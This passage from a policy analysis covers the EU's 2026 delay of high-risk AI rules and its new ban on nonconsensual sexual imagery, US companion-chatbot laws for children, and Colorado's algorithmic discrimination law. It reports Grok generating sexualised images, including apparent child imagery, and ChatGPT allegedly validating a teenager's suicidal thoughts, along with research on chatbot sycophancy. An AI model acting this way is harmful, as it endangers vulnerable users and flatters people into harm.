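The high-risk rules also had practical problems. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on to comply, and several governments had not set up enforcement authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act and some related rules (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*).

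Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and gave final approval in June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline it postponed. These are the dates in the final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
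| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The executives got most of the delay they wanted on high-risk rules but none on those for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery to a separate law, simplified paperwork for smaller companies and weakened a duty to train staff in AI.

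The postponement will let some systems avoid the requirements even after they take effect. A high-risk system already on the market at that point is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. New copies of an exempt system are also exempt. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, which would have applied from the start under the original date.

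The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a cost-based reason for the delay. According to its preamble, the missing standards risked raising costs in a way that "does not justify maintaining their initial date of application". This resembles cost-benefit balancing, but the preamble does not estimate the harm to job applicants or borrowers during the extra 16 months. The delay may still have been right, because rules that nobody knows how to follow, and that some countries have no authority to enforce, would have protected people less than the Act intended.

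### Grok and the ban on sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature in January, and on January 26 the Commission opened an investigation under a separate law on online platforms.

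The Commission's November proposal contained no ban on such tools. In January members of Parliament called for a ban, and in March both Parliament and the member states added one to their versions of the Omnibus. The final law does not name Grok. Its preamble refers to the "widespread use" of AI systems that make this material and to an "urgent need" for a prohibition.

The scandal very likely caused the change. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019, and schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, were victims of one in 2023. Legislators knew about the problem when they passed the Act in 2024. They required labels on deepfakes, and a separate directive told member states to make sharing fake sexual images a crime, but they did not ban the tools until two months of headlines had drawn attention to the harm. Better image generators would probably have increased the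 pressure anyway, but they do not explain why both institutions acted in the same month.

The new ban is absolute for systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. For general image generators such as Grok's, the ban works as a duty of care. The developer breaks the law only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions against them. Those precautions could include filtering training data, refusing certain requests and blocking users who get round the safeguards.

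A business that uses AI to make such images also breaks the law, even if the tool is legal. A private person who makes them at home does not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so that case is left to criminal law.

### How one package could do both

The high-risk rules put costs on thousands of European companies, which had trade associations and sympathetic governments. The people the rules protect, such as an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects, mostly never find out they were harmed. James Q. Wilson's scheme would predict that the companies get their way. The ban on undressing apps affected a few makers of disreputable apps and an American company with few defenders in Brussels. The victims were easy to picture, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps publicly.

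The timetable helped too. Companies needed the Omnibus to pass before August 2, so Parliament and the governments could add anything they both wanted. A separate ban would have needed a new Commission proposal and probably taken much more than six months. The package also gave politicians two achievements to choose from. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the law through Parliament, presented simplification as a way to keep technology companies in Europe, according to ComplexDiscovery. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who shared that role, emphasised the ban, according to AI CERTs. The Commission put both in the headline of its press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

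The legislators may also have simply responded to the merits. The sexual images were doing severe harm and a ban cost legitimate businesses little, whereas the high-risk rules were expensive and not ready. But this does not explain why the Act left the undressing apps alone for two years. Vogel's account of European strictness after 1990, in which scandals move public opinion, fits the ban better than the delay, which followed pressure from business and trouble with standards.

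### The four coding questions

| Question | Bans | High-risk duties | General-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Mostly early for the eight original bans. Late for sexual images, which had harmed many people | Mixed. Some uses had documented victims, such as Dutch families whom a risk-scoring system helped to accuse wrongly of benefit fraud, but others had few | Early. No model had caused a catastrophe |
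| How stringent? | Ban, with prior approval for police exceptions and a duty of care for general image generators | Duty of care, with outside approval for some systems. Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Disclosure for all, and a duty of care for models with systemic risk |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Mostly the government, which must show that a practice falls under the ban. Police must justify each use of an exception | The developer, which must demonstrate compliance but usually checks itself | The developer, which must rebut the presumption of systemic risk or justify its safety decisions |
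| Was there a benefit test? | No. The impact assessment covered only the four bans proposed in 2021, and it could not stop them on cost grounds | Partly. Officials estimated costs but not benefits, and the benefits did not have to exceed the costs | No. Legislators added the rules after the impact assessment |

The eight original bans are mostly precautionary, though their supporters argued more from rights than from uncertain harm. The ban on sexual images is mixed, because it came late and without a benefit test. The high-risk duties are the closest thing to balancing in the Act, especially since the Omnibus, and are best classified as mixed. The rules for models with systemic risk are precautionary and much stricter than SB 53. They come close to strong precaution because the developer must justify its decision to release a model, but they fall short because the developer can act before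 any official agrees.

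## Companion chatbots and children

The EU banned undressing apps after a scandal whose victims were easy to picture. In the United States, parents whose children had died after months of talking to chatbots had a similar influence on lawmakers. Companion chatbots are AI systems that keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations, as a friend, romantic partner or counsellor. Some companies market them that way, such as Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT can play the same role because they remember earlier conversations, use emotional language and tend to agree with the user. This tendency to agree, which researchers call sycophancy, arises partly because developers train models on human ratings and people like to be agreed with.

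### Lawsuits, an inquiry and a hearing

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had developed a romantic attachment to one of its characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In September 2025 the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, sued Character.AI. Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had contributed to a death.

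Federal officials responded quickly but did not regulate. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. The commission was using its power to gather information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican.

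California's legislature had already passed two bills by the time the parents testified, so the testimony cannot explain why lawmakers passed them, though Governor Newsom was still deciding whether to sign. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that New York had also enacted some transparency and safety rules for companion chatbots earlier that year.

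### What Newsom signed and what he vetoed

On October 13, 2025, Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which had passed the Senate by 33 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Under the law, operators of companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They may not run a chatbot without a published protocol for handling talk of suicide, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

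From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of rule when evidence is scarce, because it produces more evidence.

Assembly Bill 1064, which Newsom vetoed, was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. According to the official analysis, California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), these included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, having sexual conversations, and putting a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

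The supporters thought this list was short and covered only extreme behaviour. But a language model can produce almost any sentence, so a company that had to rule one out in advance might never be able to release a chatbot to children. A coalition of technology companies argued that ordinary advice about healthy eating could encourage a user's undisclosed eating disorder. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old about Santa Claus. These objections are strong for eating advice and flattery, which depend on context, but weaker for sexual conversation, which companies can filter with some success. In a letter asking for the veto, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies accepted that late amendments had improved the bill but still called its definitions vague (CCIA, 2025).

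In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent". He objected that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and wrote that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" through such a ban. He weighed a lost benefit against a harm, as he had with SB 1047, and again put no number on either.

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." TechNet, an association of technology executives, praised the veto for protecting students' access to learning tools. Lobbying may have affected the decision, but Newsom's fear of a total ban was reasonable given the bill's wording.

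### Adam's Law

In early 2026 Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI, which it had been criticising, to put a chatbot measure on California's ballot. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure and the process, and the partners dropped the measure. Many of its ideas moved into Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, along with 12 others on children and technology.

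The final text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers most of the behaviour on AB 1064's list and adds more, such as expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. The main change is that AB 1064 would have required a chatbot that could not foreseeably do these things, whereas Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so a company can comply even if its measures sometimes fail.

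Most of the duties start in July 2027. An operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce those it finds. By default, the chatbot must stop for children after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are also off by default for children.

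Over the summer, legislators softened the version of the bill described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

| | June 2026 version | Signed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Every year, once the attorney general had written rules for them | By January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
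| Child at risk | Tell a linked parent within 12 hours | Tell a linked parent, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line |
| Compensation for families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive ones |
| Outside research | Researchers could study anonymised audit data | No such access |

When chatbot operators detect a threat of self-harm, the text of California's law lets them either alert parents or offer a crisis line, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that they must alert parents. One argument for this flexibility is that some children are in danger from their parents.

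The law may also leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and the deletion would normally take effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement rules start on July 1, 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, California will have fewer specific protections for children during those months than it had in 2026, though the suicide protocol will stay in force.

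Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### Other states and Congress

New York went further in October 2026. Governor Hochul, who was running for re-election, signed a law that forbids a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to minors, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The forbidden features include pretending to be human, encouraging emotional dependence and having sexual conversations. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), but a court could also order a company to shut the chatbot down. LaCasse reports in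 *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which doesn't need government identification, and then delete the data. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

In the same month eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

Members of Congress have introduced many bills on companion chatbots, but none has become law. The strictest is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. The bill would avoid the foreseeability question that troubled Newsom, but it would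 impose the total ban he feared.

Milder bills also have sponsors from both parties. The Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff proposed a federal framework for chatbots and children (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A month later, the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

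The House passed a broader package on children's online safety by a wide margin in June 2026, but the Senate had different versions (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By late October the two chambers had not agreed, and Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. As with loss of control, members who want strict rules have split their support among rival bills.

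### Italy and Australia

In February 2023, before any of these deaths, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that the app did not check ages and could harm children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined the company €5 million. European privacy law allowed this because it requires companies to show a legal basis for using personal data and lets regulators step in without proving that anyone has been hurt. No American agency had a comparable power over chatbots.

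Since March 2026, industry codes registered by Australia's eSafety Commissioner under the country's online safety law have required companion chatbots to keep sexual material and content about self-harm away from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### Character.AI gives up its youngest users

On October 29, 2025, 16 days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Newsom had feared the law would make companies do this, but Character.AI did it voluntarily. This only partly supports his critics, because Character.AI was selling entertainment, and Newsom worried about minors losing access to tools that students also use to learn. OpenAI and Meta kept their teenage users and added parental controls.

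Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its users' conversations were among the assets for sale, and 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service would continue and the buyer would get adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

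The lawsuits, the loss of young users and competition from larger companies may each have contributed to the bankruptcy. The case shows a limit of relying on courts, because families who sue after a death may find that the company has too little money left to pay them.

### What researchers know about young users

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly. About a third used them for social purposes, and about a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot said or did. The group was lobbying for AB 1064 at the time, and its figures include general assistants used as companions. A survey cited by Minnesota's attorney general found that about half of teenagers used companion chatbots.

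In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and elsewhere posed as teenagers with urgent problems, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault, in conversations with 25 popular chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately 83 percent of the time and companion chatbots 22 percent. This is good evidence that companion chatbots handled emergencies badly, but the study did not measure what happened to real children.

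The evidence of benefit is mostly self-reported. Ryan McBain and colleagues, also in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it at least somewhat helpful. Nobody checked whether the advice was good, and a user may like a sycophantic answer that harms them. Still, some of these young people may have had nobody else to ask, and a ban would be a loss for them.

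The strongest experiments recruited adults. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks, by voice or text and on personal or other topics. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The Assembly committee's analysis also cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Stanford researchers, which found that AI models endorsed users' behaviour, even when it was deceptive or illegal, 49 percent more often than people did. In the study's experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. This is causal evidence of the kind of harm that Adam's Law addresses by restricting excessive flattery, though damage to an adult's relationships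 is very different from a child becoming suicidal.

A teenager's suicide after using an AI companion does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. Well over 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide every year. If most teenagers have tried an AI companion, hundreds of those who die will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. The families who have sued have stronger evidence, because they have transcripts of what the chatbots wrote. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies, but not what the child would have done without those replies.

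Lawmakers acted after documented deaths but before anyone had causal evidence that companion chatbots harm children. Waiting for a trial would not have settled the most serious question, because no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Reminders and crisis referrals impose little burden, so this evidence is enough to justify them. The specific limits in Adam's Law are harder to justify, because none of these studies shows that two hours a day is safer than three.

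### The coalition and the industry's arguments

Parents were the most visible campaigners on the issue, and several worked directly with legislators. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed the bills, as did Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from both parties wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots' sexual and manipulative conversations with children, and asked the companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them. The California Senate first passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none.

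Arguments that had worked against catastrophic-risk bills were less effective against child safety bills. A two-hour limit for 14-year-olds has no obvious effect on competition with China. The complaint that there was "little scientific evidence" had been effective when the harm was a hypothetical mass-casualty attack, but it was less persuasive beside the printed conversations of a child who had died. Companies also had trouble calling safeguards unworkable after adopting similar ones themselves. Even Donald Trump, whose December 2025 executive order attacked state AI laws, said his proposed federal override should leave child safety laws alone.

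This fits James Q. Wilson's scheme because the beneficiaries included organised parents with an obvious claim to be heard, and the lawsuits created the scandal.

The industry changed its approach and kept some influence. OpenAI supported Adam's Law. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) led the trade associations that opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but it called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and preferred it to a ballot measure. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that by September 2026 technology companies were helping to write state laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

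Some objections came from groups with less commercial interest in the outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill, because it would impose one model of parenting on every family (Mullin 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, warned of "moral panic". Its report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), counted nearly 100 state bills and recommended transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of age checks and bans. Age checks are the most serious of these concerns because a company cannot identify children without also checking adults.

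### The four coding questions

| Question | SB 243 (signed 2025) | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119, Adam's Law (signed 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Late for reported deaths, early for causal evidence | Same as SB 243 | Later, with more lawsuits and some experiments on adults |
| How stringent? | Disclosure, with a duty of care on suicide and sexual images | Ban for minors unless the chatbot met the safety standard | Duty of care, with default time limits and later audits |
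| Who bears the burden of proof? | The injured user, who must show a violation | The developer, in effect, because it could offer the chatbot to minors only if harm was not foreseeable | Shared. The developer must assess risks before release, but a prosecutor or family must prove a violation |
| Was there a benefit test? | No | No. Newsom weighed lost benefits in his veto message without estimating them | No |

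SB 243 and Adam's Law are mixed cases, because they followed a series of reported deaths but did not have to pass a benefit test. Of the bills that state legislatures passed in these cases, AB 1064 came closest to strong precaution, since a developer that could not rule out harm would have had to turn children away.

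## Algorithmic discrimination in Colorado

When a biased program turns someone down for a job or an apartment, that person usually sees only the rejection, whereas bereaved parents could show legislators what a chatbot had written to their child. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination, but it replaced the law two years later without ever having enforced it.

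### A tenant's score

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment near Boston. SafeRent, a company whose software scores applicants for landlords, gave her 324 points and recommended refusing her. She had a good reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher that would have covered most of the rent. She and others sued, alleging that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, before any court had decided whether the score was discriminatory. It also agreed to restrict its scoring of voucher holders.

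Bias in such programs is well documented, but researchers know much less about how many people it harms. In a 2024 experiment, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models real résumés and changed only the names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests. The best evidence from actual use comes from health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care measured illness by past spending. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 18 to 47 percent.

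A biased program may discriminate less than a person making the same decision. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2019 that Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages than comparable white borrowers, but that lending algorithms discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders.

Victims also have trouble recognising this harm, because the pattern is visible only to somebody who has the totals. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a program passes 300 of the men and 220 of the women. The women's pass rate is 73 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent threshold that federal agencies have used since 1978 as a rough test for discrimination. At the men's rate, 80 more women would have passed, but nobody can tell which of the 780 rejected women those 80 are.

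### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems and companies that use them, called deployers. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a decision about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination as treatment or effects that were already unlawful.

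An employer that ranked applicants with such a program would have had to:

- run a programme for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a major change to the system, covering its purpose, benefits, data, performance and risk of discrimination
- tell applicants about the system before it affected a decision
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible
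- tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the system had discriminated

Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for these assessments and publish a statement on how they managed the risk. Under certain conditions, employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from the programme and the assessments, but they still had to provide notices and appeals.

These duties applied even if nobody had been harmed, so the attorney general could have acted against an employer that skipped its assessment without a complaint from a rejected applicant. An ordinary discrimination case, by contrast, starts with somebody who believes they were wronged. The law resembled the EU's high-risk duties in this respect, though it required no registration or outside checks. If a company followed the required steps, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the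 attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption.

### Two years of retreat

The bill passed four weeks after it was introduced, and the House approved it 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations". He warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports.

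Polis asked legislators to revise the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the 2025 regular session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and a special session that August only postponed the start to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group to draft a replacement.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to alter its training data to fit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Fifteen days later, the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It alleged that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences between groups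 and exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The exemption was narrower than that description suggests, since it covered companies that used AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers, or to test their own systems for bias. The department's other argument applies far beyond AI, because federal employment law has also restricted unintentional discrimination since the Supreme Court's *Griggs* decision in 1971.

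On April 27 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The order came three days after the department intervened, so it is poor evidence of how a court would have ruled on the constitutional arguments. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who wrote the 2024 law, also sponsored this one, and Republicans including the Senate minority leader, Lisa Frizell, joined him.

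The lawsuit probably affected the timing of the changes to the law more than their content. Polis had stated his objections nearly two years before xAI sued, and legislators were already trying to amend the law. The approaching start date, the suit and the Justice Department's involvement made it much harder for legislators to end another session without agreement.

### What is in force in December 2026

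In early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither its 2024 law nor the 2026 law that replaces it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old duties only on January 1, 2027, the day the new ones begin, although its rulemaking provisions took effect in May. On a literal reading, the 2024 law has therefore been in effect since June 30. But only the attorney general could enforce it, and Phil Weiser, who holds that office, confirmed that he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Lawyers commonly treat the 2024 law as dead, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". Until January, a rejected applicant can rely only on older laws against discrimination.

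| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, and the data used | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days, with more on request |
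| Human review | If technically feasible | As far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Time to correct a violation | No fixed period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The new law still makes developers tell their customers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and training data. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is stricter than the old one on liability. When somebody sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, courts must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can shift liability for its own acts to the other by contract.

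The landlord of a Colorado tenant in Mary Louis's position would have to explain what part the score played. The tenant could correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and ask a trained person with the power to overrule the program to look at evidence such as her reference. The legislature kept these protections for individuals but removed the ones that could reveal a pattern, so nobody would have to check whether the program turned down voucher holders or Black applicants at a higher rate.

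Weiser must adopt rules for the new law by January 1. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a timetable that would publish final rules shortly before companies must follow them. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for at least 12 months. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

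### The federal effort to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Donald Trump tried to limit such laws through Executive Order 14365, which singled out Colorado's as one that might force AI models to produce false results. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

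A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on courts and Congress. The xAI case appears to be the government's first attempt since the order to strike down such a law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, but had not appeared when the Justice Department intervened in late April (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

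In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the law it wanted Congress to pass. Both the order and the framework would have spared state laws on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI. The framework would also have let states keep their general fraud laws and their control over where companies build data centres. Neither document protected laws written specifically against algorithmic discrimination.

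On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would have weighed catastrophic risk partly against a model's benefits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have suspended state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the suspension would cover laws "related to AI development". Colorado's rules for landlords and employers concern the use of AI, so they might have survived, but its documentation duties for developers would have been at greater risk.

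Unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats objected within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress has not passed an override, but Colorado still retreated from its original law, partly because the threat of pre-emption makes a law harder to defend. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal campaign and the EU's delay of its own high-risk rules among the concerns behind the replacement.

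### Who counted the costs

In the most prominent estimate, the Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group in Colorado, projected that the 2024 law would reduce employment in the state by about 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion by 2030. That is more than 1 percent of Colorado's jobs, a very large effect for a law that mainly required assessments, notices and appeals. The projection did not account for any benefit to people who would otherwise have lost a job or a home. Frizell said that the law "actually ran some off", meaning technology businesses, but gave no number (CBS News, *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*).

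The state did not produce a competing estimate. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that Weiser's office had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The legislature did budget $46,190 for the state's own first-year costs under the new law. That covers less than half of one employee's time, so enforcement will probably be limited.

### The coalitions

Unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates defended the 2024 law. The Colorado Technology Association, start-up founders, investors and employers wanted to narrow it, and by 2026 the federal government supported them. Unlike the chip controls or SB 53, the law affected businesses in almost every industry, because most large employers, lenders and insurers use software to sort people. Under James Q. Wilson's scheme such businesses usually win, but Rodriguez championed the law and got it passed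 quickly, before most of them had organised against it. Similar bills failed in Connecticut, where one stalled in 2024 after the Democratic governor threatened a veto, and in Virginia, where the Republican governor vetoed one in 2025.

No alarm event helped the law. SafeRent's settlement got some press coverage, but a low tenant score did not upset the public the way a child's death did. In the same 2026 session, the Colorado legislature passed a law protecting minors who use chatbots. It also passed a bill restricting the use of surveillance data to set prices and wages, which Polis vetoed (Vivek 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The same officials accepted new rules for children while cutting back or blocking rules on how companies treat workers and customers in general.

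Supporters of the replacement could reasonably argue that discrimination was already illegal and that a court can compensate a rejected applicant. This is a good reason for lighter rules in advance, but only if the applicant knows enough to sue.

### The four coding questions

| Question | SB 24-205 (signed 2024) | SB 26-189 (signed 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How early? | Mixed. Researchers had documented bias, but the duties applied before anyone showed harm to a particular person | Late. The evidence had not weakened since 2024 |
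| How stringent? | Duty of care, with disclosure | Disclosure, with a qualified right to human review |
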